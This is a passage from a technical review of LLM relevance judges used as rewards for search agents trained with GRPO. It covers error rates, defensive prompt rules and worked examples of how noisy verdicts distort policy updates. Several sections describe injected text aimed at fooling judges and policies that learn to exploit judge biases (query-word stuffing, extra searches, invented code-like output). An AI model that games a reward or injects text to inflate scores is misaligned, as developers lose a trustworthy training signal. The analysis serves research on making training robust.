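They count both outcomes as successful attacks, but only the highest grade contradicts the scale, which reserves it for passages dedicated to the query. A search agent can still use a passage that contains both the needed fact and an advertisement. The result is more worrying when the added text is harmful. GPT-4o gave the highest grade to 63% of passages with random sentences added, and still gave it to 41% when the added sentences were hateful and of similar length.

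Tamber and Lin then added two defensive rules to GPT-4o's prompt. The first required a score of 0 for passages with harmful content irrelevant to the query, and the second prohibited a score of 3 for passages with completely unrelated content.

| Measure | 2019, usual prompt | 2019, defensive | 2020, usual prompt | 2020, defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence, grade 3 | 42.5% | 9.8% | 42.2% | 11.1% |
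| Unrelated sentence, grade 2 or 3 | 96.6% | 89.5% | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| Hateful sentence, grade 2 or 3 | 76.9% | 16.9% | 78.4% | 17.3% |
| Average distance from human grade | 0.563 | 0.637 | 0.461 | 0.564 |

The rules had roughly the effects their wording suggests. Most of the 3s for passages with an unrelated sentence disappeared, although about 90% of these passages still received at least a 2. Most passages with a hateful sentence fell below 2. But the judge's average distance from the human grades grew by 0.07 on one collection and 0.10 on the other, so the rules made it less accurate on ordinary passages. Tamber and Lin don't identify the cause, but web passages often contain some unrelated text, and the judge may have started to grade them lower for it.

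Another kind of injection is text aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the passage is relevant. Most of the large models in Alaofi and colleagues' study ignored such claims in random-word passages. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that injections misled the judge much more often with different instructions and two newer open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. Its passages came from the 2022 track, with text inserted in eight languages.

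Even without any inserted text, both models overestimated relevance more often than they underestimated it. GPT-OSS overestimated it in about 20% of cases and underestimated it in 3% to 5%. For Qwen3-32B, which Wen and colleagues used as the teacher for their query scorer, the rates were about 25% and 3%. The paper gives two slightly different baselines for each model. Inserting instructions in English raised the overestimation rate to 69% for GPT-OSS and 54% for Qwen. With instructions in the other languages, the rate ranged from 18% to 38% for GPT-OSS, so some instructions had no effect, and from 31% to 62% for Qwen.

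Query phrases had a smaller but steadier effect, with overestimates of 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS and 30% to 38% for Qwen. They were also harder to remove. Vo and colleagues tried PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model deletes injected text before the judge reads the passage. It caught instructions in any language but usually left query phrases in place because they don't look like an attack. A modified version removed nearly all the exact queries but missed some paraphrases. Both versions could also delete legitimate text. Even after filtering, irrelevant text written to resemble an ordinary passage produced overestimates of up to 35% for Qwen.

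### Older and newer models

Early judges often made the opposite error, rejecting relevant documents. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC assessors on 90% of the irrelevant documents but only 50% of the relevant ones. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), one prompt led the model to reject 44% of the documents, while the assessors rejected 33%. When the model accepted a document, the assessors agreed 94% of the time. By contrast, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that assessors were stricter than UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of the judge behind Microsoft's search engine Bing.

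Newer models still accept irrelevant items and reject relevant ones. *PrionNER* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to select research abstracts about prion diseases. In a manual check of 1,383 abstracts, the model had found 97.8% of the relevant ones, but the published figures imply that it also accepted about 18% of the irrelevant ones. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched images with captions. In one collection, it missed about a third of the pairs that a human expert accepted.

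*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares successive versions of the same models and finds no consistent improvement. With the UMBRELA prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered the share of grades that matched the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on the 2019 track. With the EXAM prompting method, the same replacement raised the share from 39.0% to 45.1%. Gemini Flash did best in version 3.6 and slightly worse in 3.7 and 3.8. With EXAM, the share fell from 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B to 15.2% for Qwen3-8B, then rose to 56.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the combination of model and prompt, and a prompt that worked with an old version can work poorly with a new one.

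How well a judge performs also depends on the passages. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) tested judges on 858 sets of passages taken from unrelated conversations. Qwen3-14B accepted none of them, Microsoft's phi-4 accepted 4.1%, and several small judges accepted between 6.8% and 30.7%. *ARHN* (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a harder test: 500 queries, each paired with a "hard negative", a passage that resembles a relevant one but isn't labeled relevant. Two people decided which of these passages were actually relevant. Kappa between their decisions and the model's was only 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.37 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

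The hard pairs are closer to what a search agent encounters, because a search engine has already removed most of the unrelated pages. A low false-positive rate on random passages is weak evidence of a low rate on the hard pairs.

### Forty-two judges on the same passages

*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) shows how much judges can differ on identical material. Its LLMJudge collection contains 42 sets of labels from eight teams, all for the same 4,423 query-passage pairs from the 2023 track. Human assessors accepted 27% of the pairs, while the judges accepted between 2% and 60%. Of the 42 judges, 28 accepted more pairs than the human assessors did, and the other 14 accepted fewer.

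The table compares five of them. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when the order is identical. Here it compares the ranking of search systems based on the judge's labels with the ranking based on human labels.

| Judge | Underlying model | Share accepted | Kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMA-4prompts | Llama 3 8B, four separate criteria | 60% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| RMITIR-llama70B | Llama 3 70B | 46% | 0.27 | 0.94 |
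| willia-umbrela1 | GPT-4o | 19% | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| prophet-setting2 | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on older TREC labels | 15% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| prophet-setting4 | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on more labels | 7% | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The same small Llama model accepted 60% of the passages in one set-up and 7% in another, so a model's tendency to overrate passages can vary with the set-up. Most of the GPT-4o judges were stricter than the assessors. Kappa on the four-grade scale never exceeded 0.29.

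The rankings of search systems were nevertheless almost the same. TREMA-4prompts accepted more than twice as many passages as the humans did, and prophet-setting2 about half as many, yet both had a tau of 0.95. If a judge accepts too many passages from every search system, all their scores rise and their order stays the same. Averaging over many questions also partly cancels the errors on individual questions.

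Training offers less of this protection, because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes an earlier large comparison in which rankings based on model labels matched those based on human labels well overall but less well on individual topics. A high tau is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work well as a reward.

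### The case for these judges

The judges have a good record when used for their original purpose. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites work in which system rankings based on model labels correlated with those based on human labels at a tau of 0.8 or more, and another study in which models generally did better than paid crowd workers.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Alaofi and colleagues compared how well their models agreed with human labels to earlier measurements of how well people agree with each other. Most of the more capable models had kappa values within the human range, and GPT-4o matched the highest agreement among people who had experience with the task but no special knowledge of the topic. The comparison is approximate because the human figures come from other collections. They also point to evidence that people, too, are influenced by words that match the query.

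Some apparent false positives come from gaps in the gold labels. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, some near-verbatim copies of a gold passage counted as irrelevant because they had different identifiers. Accepting such a copy is correct, but an evaluation against the gold labels counts it as an error. This matters for any test of a search agent's judge on the open web, where copies are common.

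Some of the false positives above therefore reflect doubtful labels and legitimate disagreement. Neither can explain why GPT-4 gave the highest grade to strings of random words, which no assessor would consider relevant. The planted-text experiments are better evidence of a defect in the judges than the overall disagreement rates, though they use passages that a search agent would seldom see.

### Rejected intermediate evidence

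A judge can also reject a passage that the agent needed. This is most likely when a question takes two steps. Suppose the question is "In which city was the director of 'Jaws' born?" The agent first has to find the director's name, Steven Spielberg, and then look up his birthplace, Cincinnati. The table shows the verdicts to expect from a judge that follows its instructions, depending on which text it compares each result with.

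| Search result | Agent's query | Whole question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage naming Spielberg as the director of "Jaws" | accept | reject: related, but no answer | reject |
| Biography that gives Cincinnati as his birthplace | accept | accept, if the judge knows that he directed "Jaws" | accept |
| Guide to museums in Cincinnati | accept, if the agent asked for museums | reject | may accept |

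The first passage contains half of the solution but has nothing in common with the reference answer, "Cincinnati", so ReSeek's answer-based score could wrongly rate it as irrelevant. Leaving out the reference answer doesn't solve the problem, because the TREC scale gives a 1 to passages that seem related to the query but don't answer it, and a 1 counts as irrelevant. A judge that applies this scale to the whole question will reject the passage even if it reads it correctly.

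A judge's average true-positive rate can hide how often it rejects first-step passages. In a hypothetical test of 100 two-step questions, each with one supporting passage per step, an answer-based judge might accept 90 second-step passages but only 10 first-step ones. Its true-positive rate would be 100 out of 200, or 0.5, but only 0.1 for an agent that has completed just the first step. The judge's verdict would be most useful on these attempts, because they usually end in a wrong answer and so earn no outcome reward.

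TREC's newer evaluations use a scale that gives credit for partial answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers split each long request into shorter parts. A request about the role of sport in society, for example, has separate parts on athletes' pay, inclusion and equipment. A passage that covers one part gets a 2 and counts as relevant, and passages that cover more get higher grades.

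On this scale, the passage naming Spielberg would count as relevant if one of the parts were "who directed 'Jaws'". But the parts of the TREC requests don't depend on each other, and a reader can list them before searching. In a two-step question, the second part depends on the answer to the first. A judge would need the decomposed question or the agent's earlier results to recognise that a biography of Spielberg is relevant. None of the studies described here measures how often judges reject intermediate evidence on such questions.

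### Which errors matter for training

For training, the size of an error matters less than its pattern. A simple model of the judge's score $s$ for a search result $x$ on question $q$ separates the main possibilities:

$$s(q,x) = r(q,x) + b_q + f(q,x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the correct score for the result. The term $b_q$ is an error common to all results for the question, $f$ is a systematic error that depends on the result, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that varies between verdicts.

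Random error averages out over many verdicts, but judges that grade one passage at a time at low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random, seem to make few random errors. Across three runs of the same Llama judge in the LLMJudge collection, the number of passages at each grade differed by at most four. Asking the same judge again would thus mostly repeat its errors. Asking different models may not help much either, if they share the same tendencies. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Fröbe, Parry and colleagues whose title states that model assessors agree more with one another than with humans.

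The common error $b_q$ is harmless if each attempt contains one search and the score is the whole reward, because GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. The error can do harm if a cut-off turns the scores into yes-or-no labels, as the example of Judge B showed.

The result-dependent error $f$ remains after the subtraction because it changes the differences between attempts. Most of the errors in this section are of this type, and they differ in how much the agent can influence them.

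| Error | Differs between results for one question | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating of every result | no | the number of searches |
| Query words in irrelevant text | yes | the wording of the query |
| Lower grades for short passages | yes | the sources it searches |
| Injected text | yes | the sources it searches |
| Rejected intermediate evidence | yes | the step it searches for |

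An agent writes its own search queries, although it cannot plant text in the pages they return. If the judge compares each result with the agent's query, the agent determines both what the search engine returns and the standard each result has to meet. In the SmartSearch example, the page on the wrong Kevin McCarthy would pass this comparison. Comparing results with the user's question instead removes the agent's influence over the standard, but the agent can still choose queries that return pages full of the question's own words.

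If the reward adds up the scores of all searches, the agent can gain even from uniform overrating by searching more, because each search adds another $b_q$ whether or not it finds anything.

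## What a wrong score does to a policy update

In the simplest case, the agent makes one search per attempt, and a yes-or-no judge's verdict is the whole reward. Let $p$ be the share of searches for a question that return relevant evidence. Assume for now that the judge's errors depend only on whether a result is relevant, so its TPR is the same for every relevant result and its FPR is the same for every irrelevant one.

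### Errors that depend only on relevance

The judge then accepts a share of all searches equal to

$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which is close to $q$ in a large group. After this subtraction, the expected rewards are

$$\text{relevant: } \text{TPR} - q = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(1-p)$$

$$\text{irrelevant: } \text{FPR} - q = -(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

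Relative to the mean, a perfect judge would score relevant searches $1-p$ and irrelevant ones $-p$. Errors multiply both values by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index, $J$. While $J$ is positive, relevant searches still score above the mean on average, so the errors slow learning without misdirecting it. When $J$ is zero, the average update vanishes, and when $J$ is negative, the update reinforces irrelevant searches.

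Suppose one search in ten is relevant, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.2. The judge then accepts 27% of all searches, of which 9 percentage points are relevant searches and 18 are irrelevant ones. Two thirds of the rewarded searches are therefore irrelevant, but the average update still points in the right direction.

The division by the standard deviation weakens the signal further. With a perfect judge the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and a relevant search has an advantage of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.0. With this judge it is √(0.27 × 0.73) = 0.444, and the expected advantage falls to (0.9 − 0.27) / 0.444 = 1.42. (These are values for large groups. For exactly ten attempts with one relevant search, the average over all possible errors is about 1.54.)

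El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove the general result. Errors of this kind multiply the expected update by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the judge's rewards. In the example the factor is 0.47. The same judge does more damage when relevant evidence is rarer:

| Relevant searches | Irrelevant share of rewarded searches | Advantage, perfect judge | Advantage, this judge | Factor |
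|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 67% | 3.00 | 1.42 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 96% | 9.95 | 1.71 | 0.17 |

### Slower learning or a worse result

Most research on such errors concerns verifiers, which are programs or models that check answers to mathematics and coding problems. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a verifier that makes random errors. With $p$ as the share of good attempts and $\eta$ as the learning rate, the simplest version of their model is

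$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If $J$ is positive, $p$ rises towards 1 however noisy the verifier is. They summarise this as "rate, not fate": noise changes the speed of training but not its end point. The equation also shows that training cannot start from $p = 0$, because the policy never produces a good attempt to reinforce.

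The model was tested by training a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5, on Python problems. Before training, Qwen2.5 solved about 12.8% of them at the first attempt. The unit test results were flipped at random at fixed error rates, and training was run five times for each setting.

| TPR | FPR | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
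| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model in the second row, which has the error rates of the worked example, gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for the one trained on clean verdicts. The experiment confirms the change of direction at $J = 0$, but training stopped after two passes through the data, so it can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

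The two rows with $J = 0.3$ suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The formula for the advantage predicts this when good attempts are rare. At $p = 0.1$, a relevant search has an expected advantage of 1.58 under the strict judge (TPR 0.3, FPR 0) and 0.61 under the lenient one (TPR 1, FPR 0.7), because the false positives increase the standard deviation. Rad and colleagues instead relate the difference to the speed of learning late in training, but their own late-stage rates are better for the judge without false negatives.

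The "rate, not fate" result also depends on leaving out the KL penalty, a term that pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Rad and colleagues switched it off in their experiments. With the penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward signal leaves the policy closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise then lowers the final accuracy, however long training lasts.

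The amount by which the judge's errors lower final accuracy depends on the weight of the KL penalty. For a model that starts at 10% accuracy, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 45% with a perfect judge and 31% with the example judge if the weight is 1. With a weight of 0.1, both end close to 100%. The formula assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy, which real training doesn't do, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The effect is relevant to search agents because Huang and colleagues trained theirs with a KL penalty.

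### Irrelevant results that the judge prefers

The assumption behind this reassuring result fails for relevance judges. Their errors depend on the text, as the experiments with query words, length and injected text showed. Suppose the policy sometimes produces a particular pattern of search, and the judge accepts its results with probability $a$. The pattern's expected advantage is

$$\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

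This formula has no term for relevance. In the worked example, an irrelevant pattern that the judge accepts 95% of the time has an expected advantage of (0.95 − 0.27) / 0.444 = 1.53, compared with 1.42 for relevant evidence. Each occurrence of the pattern is therefore reinforced more than relevant evidence is. If the pattern is still rare, the judge's overall FPR stays near 0.2 and $J$ near 0.7, so the problem can't be detected from either figure.

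An irrelevant pattern can also become more common at a much lower acceptance rate. If the judge accepts it 35% of the time, its advantage is still +0.18, because the judge accepts only 27% of all searches. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the same condition for judges of answers: a pattern gains when the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. In the paper's experiments, policies exploited the judge only on hard prompts, where the average acceptance rate is low.

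The average rises as the pattern spreads. Suppose the pattern comes to make up 90% of searches, with 5% relevant and 5% irrelevant in other ways. The judge now accepts 91% of all searches. It accepts relevant evidence 90% of the time, which is now below average, so the update begins to discourage relevant evidence. The judge hasn't changed, but its FPR on the agent's current searches has risen from 0.2 to 0.91, and $J$ has become slightly negative.

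Systematic false negatives can misdirect training too. The previous section described a hypothetical answer-based judge that accepts 90% of second-step evidence but only 10% of first-step evidence. Suppose each kind makes up 5% of searches and the FPR is 0.2. The overall TPR is 0.5, so $J$ is 0.3 and the simple theory predicts slow but correct learning. The expected advantages tell a different story:

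| Search result | Accepted | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Second-step evidence | 90% | +1.59 |
| First-step evidence | 10% | −0.31 |
| Irrelevant | 20% | −0.07 |

The update discourages retrieving first-step evidence more strongly than retrieving irrelevant results. An agent that stops finding the director of "Jaws" can't look up his birthplace, so it may also stop making the second-step searches that the judge rewards.

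### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, directly tested the effects of systematic errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on long sums with decimals, and added one kind of error at a time to the true verdicts from an exact checker. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and found similar results with two other variants.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
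|---|---|
| Randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers, or rejects 50% of right ones | delay |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | plateau below the clean result |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain polite word | plateau below the clean result |
| Accepts any answer that contains the name of a programming language | collapse to near zero |

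The false positive rate of the checker that accepted near misses rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the full reward, so attempts within a group had tied scores and learning stopped.

The two word-based errors had different effects because the model worked differently when it used each word. It put the polite word at the start of otherwise sound arithmetic, but with the programming language's name, it learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the true advantage of all outputs that contained a given pattern. Patterns that were common at the start of training led to collapse if their average was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative average usually disappeared.

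The error rate before training poorly predicted how well the trained models did. Halving the range of accepted near misses, so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer, lowered the initial false positive rate, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. The models seem to have learned from the one-sided range to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

False negatives mostly caused delays because the models found another way to present a right answer. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. A search agent can't work around a judge that rejects every passage naming the director. Egashira and colleagues mention a similar exception, where a model can't learn a domain because the verifier rejects everything from it.

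Naturally occurring errors may be less harmful than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied tests that wrongly accepted some faulty programs. The share of these false positives did not grow during training in any of three model families, and in one it tended to fall. The paper attributes this to the tests' positive $J$. But the average did not show that, in one run, close to half of the unearned reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in certain predictable tasks.

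These results are compatible if some errors are easier for a policy to reproduce than others. A faulty program may pass a test only because of a gap specific to that task, while a single word can produce a wrong score on every arithmetic problem. A relevance judge's tendency to accept pages full of query words is more like the second case, because an agent can use similar wording for many questions. This is an argument by analogy, since none of these experiments trained a search agent.

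### Which miscalibration GRPO ignores

As the previous section noted, an error common to all the results for a question cancels when each attempt contains one search. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant also has no effect, because it multiplies their standard deviation by the same constant.

This protection disappears when the developer turns scores into yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a judge gives four attempts scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and its scores then drift upwards by 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.7, like the one in ReSeek, one attempt passes before the drift and two pass after it.

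| Original score | Advantage from scores, before and after | Advantage from verdicts, before | Advantage from verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.39 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.28 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| 0.6 | +0.28 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| 0.8 | +1.39 | +1.73 | +1.00 |

After the drift, the update reinforces the third attempt as strongly as the best one, instead of mildly discouraging it. The drift has created a false positive if the third attempt's evidence is irrelevant, or removed a false negative if it is relevant.

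A maximum score can also prevent the cancellation. If the scores above rise by 0.5 but are capped at 1, they become 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. The top three attempts no longer differ in score, so each gets an advantage of +0.58.

### A small weight in a tied group

Developers often add the judge's score to an outcome reward and give it a small weight, which seems to limit the harm a bad judge can do. But the weight has no effect in a tied group, as the earlier example with the evidence bonus showed. With $e_i$ as the judge's score for attempt $i$ and $\alpha$ as the weight, the advantage in such a group is

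$$A_i = \frac{\alpha(e_i - \bar e)}{\alpha\,\text{std}(e)} = \frac{e_i - \bar e}{\text{std}(e)}$$

The judge's errors therefore have their full effect. The table shows a group of four attempts in which the judge wrongly scores one failed attempt 1 and scores the other three 0. In the middle column, one of those three answered correctly.

| Weight | Advantage of the wrongly credited attempt, one correct answer | Advantage of the wrongly credited attempt, no correct answer |
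|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | +1.73 |
| 0.01 | −0.56 | +1.73 |

A small weight limits the harm from a wrong score when outcomes differ, because the correct answer keeps the highest reward and the wrongly credited attempt stays below the mean. It gives no protection when every attempt fails. Huang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.25 partly because offline checks showed that it preserved most outcome rankings in saved trajectories. But a group with tied outcomes has no ranking to preserve, and most groups were tied in the early Search-R1 run that *EviBack* examined.

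The small constant that implementations add to the denominator hardly changes this. Huang and colleagues add 0.000001. Even with a weight of 0.001, the standard deviation in the example is 0.00043, more than 400 times that constant.

A judge can also create an update where there should be none. Suppose eight attempts all fail and none finds relevant evidence. A perfect judge scores them equally, so there is no update. A judge with an FPR of 0.2 and independent errors accepts some results and rejects others in 83% of such groups. If it accepts exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group would get. Random errors make training noisier but favour no particular search on average. If the judge tends to accept the same irrelevant pattern, however, the updates accumulate and reinforce that pattern.

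Changing the normalisation restores the effect of the weight. Dr. GRPO, a variant that El Mansouri and colleagues also study, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The wrongly credited attempt in the tied group of four then has an advantage of 0.19 with a weight of 0.25 and 0.0075 with a weight of 0.01. The weight also keeps its effect in Huang and colleagues' query-level credit, because they apply it after standardising the evidence score.

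### Unearned credit over several searches

An agent that searches several times gives the judge several chances to make a mistake. If the false positive rate is 0.2 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in $n$ irrelevant searches is $1 - 0.8^n$.

| Irrelevant searches | Chance of at least one unearned credit | Expected sum of credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
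| 3 | 49% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 89% | 2.0 |

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, one relevant search scores 0.9 on average, while five useless searches total 1.0. A reward that adds up the verdicts therefore favors the five useless searches, even though the judge's $J$ is 0.7. A positive $J$ for single verdicts doesn't guarantee a sensible reward for a whole trajectory. GRPO compares the totals within a group and reinforces the longer attempts. If the group is tied on outcomes, giving the judge's score a small weight doesn't prevent this.

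Limiting each attempt to one credit removes part of the incentive, since searches after the first accepted one earn nothing. But an attempt with five useless searches still has a 67% chance of earning that credit, compared with 20% for an attempt with one useless search.

The assumption that the judge's errors are independent is doubtful here. If the agent repeats a query and the search engine returns the same passage, a consistent judge will give the same verdict. Five copies of an irrelevant search then have a 20% chance of earning a total of 5 and an 80% chance of earning nothing, so the expected total is still 1.0. To avoid rewarding repetition, Huang and colleagues reward a search only if it raises the attempt's evidence score above its previous maximum. Their score comes from annotated passages, so it rarely rises by mistake. A learned judge would also have to identify which evidence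 is new.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, a simple formula removes the bias from the reward. With $\tilde r$ as the judge's verdict, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the worked example, an accepted search receives a reward of (1 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one receives −0.29. Relevant searches then average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and irrelevant ones average 0, as they would with a perfect judge. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the backward correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

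Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction. The formula only shifts and rescales the verdicts, and GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore avoid dividing by the group's own standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues either use Dr. GRPO or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have.

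Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate (1 − TPR). It multiplies the update for an accepted attempt by this rate and the update for a rejected attempt by the rate minus 1. With a TPR of 0.9, these multipliers are +0.1 and −0.9. The average multiplier is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for a relevant search and −0.7 for an irrelevant one, so the correction improves the policy only by discouraging irrelevant searches.

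Both groups report gains on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cai and colleagues averaged accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% |
| Language-model judge | 27.0% |
| Checker, with a language model reviewing its rejections | 30.1% |
| The same review used for the forward correction | 33.7% |

All four models did worse when trained with the language-model judge as the only reward than with the rule-based checker. Training with the judge lowered the accuracy of one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, from 12.6% to 8.7%.

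El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correction raised one model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, and most of the other gains were between 2 and 5 points. They also trained a model with ordinary GRPO and again with the backward correction followed by the usual standardisation. By their own argument these updates are practically identical, but with one reward model accuracy fell from 76.5% with ordinary GRPO to 72.8% with the correction. They take the drop as confirmation that the correction also needs the adjusted standard deviation. Chance differences between runs seem a likelier cause, and if so, several of the reported gains are no larger than those differences.

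Knowing the average error rates exactly would not fix the main problem with relevance judges. The irrelevant pattern that the judge accepts 95% of the time has an average corrected reward of (0.95 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.07, while relevant evidence has 1. Under the forward correction, the pattern averages +0.05 and relevant evidence 0. Both formulas use only the verdict, so neither can rank relevant evidence above a pattern that the judge accepts more often. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which would make a misdirected update larger without correcting its direction.

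Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on the format of the answer. The checker missed 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 in all of them. Without correction, average accuracy fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6%. The simple theory doesn't explain this fall, since $J$ was positive for every format. The corrections raised accuracy to 31.2% and 31.9%, which is encouraging, but the test did not include the varying false-positive rates found in relevance judges.

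The rates are also hard to estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues measure them once, before training, on right answers and artificially altered ones. Doing the same for a relevance judge would mean testing it on supporting passages and unrelated ones, which would underestimate the FPR on search results, where irrelevant pages look similar to supporting ones. Cai and colleagues update their estimate during training by having a language model review a sample of the rejected answers. This suits a rule-based checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer, but relevance judges often accept passages they should reject, and reviewing their rejections would not find those errors.

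Using correct verdicts occasionally may help more than rescaling wrong ones. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at every tenth step, the runs that had reached a plateau mostly recovered. The run that had collapsed still did so, but more slowly, and it recovered only when they used the exact checker at every second step. In most cases the models kept the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning, so that checker's FPR still rose to 1. A developer with annotated passages for some questions could try the same with a search agent, but the annotations would have to cover enough of the training to outweigh what the judge wrongly rewards in the rest.

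## Ways of feeding the score into training

The damage from a wrong verdict can depend on where the developer uses it in the reward calculation. SmartSearch and Dai et al. add the judge's score to the reward for the whole attempt. A developer can instead assign the score to the single search it describes, count it only when the final answer is right, or use it to divide the outcome advantage among the searches of a successful attempt. The table shows the effect under GRPO when the judge accepts one useless search.

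| Use of the score | In a failed attempt | In a group where every attempt fails | In a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the attempt's reward | raises the whole attempt, within the limits of the weight | sets the direction of the update | raises the whole attempt |
| Credited to the search | raises that query and lowers other attempts' queries at the same step | same | same |
| Paid only with a right answer | no effect | no effect | raises the attempt above other successful ones |
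| Divides the outcome advantage | no effect | no effect | moves credit from other searches to the useless one |

### Adding the score to the attempt's reward

Let $r_i$ be the outcome reward of attempt $i$ and $e_{it}$ the new evidence credit that it earns with search $t$. With a weight $\alpha$, the reward becomes

$$R_i = r_i + \alpha\sum_t e_{it}$$

Because the resulting advantage applies to the whole attempt, a wrong score for one search also reinforces the other searches and the final answer.

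The weight on the evidence credit determines how often it outweighs the outcome. Huang and colleagues measured this on 3,840 saved attempts, five per question, before training with such a reward. When the credit was based on answer match, a weight of 0.25 reversed the order of 1.49% of the pairs of attempts whose answers differed in F1, and a weight of 1 reversed 3.90%.

As the previous section showed, the weight makes almost no difference in tied groups. The saved attempts included 183 groups in which every answer scored zero. Credit for answer match separated the attempts in 35 of these groups, and in the other 148 all five attempts had made equal progress. If the attempts in those 148 groups found nothing and made one search each, a judge with an FPR of 0.2 and independent errors would create a false update in 67% of them, or about 100 groups, compared with the 35 where an update was warranted.

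*InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried a bonus of this kind with a learned judge, on a 14-billion-parameter agent that searches the live web and opens pages. The team built each training question from several entities that the agent has to find, so it knows which ones to check for. A small reranker takes each entity's name as the query and scores the texts that the agent retrieved. The entity counts as found if the top score is close to 1. A right answer earns 1, and a failed attempt earns the share of entities found, multiplied by a weight.

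| Benchmark | No bonus | Bonus with weight 0.5 | Bonus with weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
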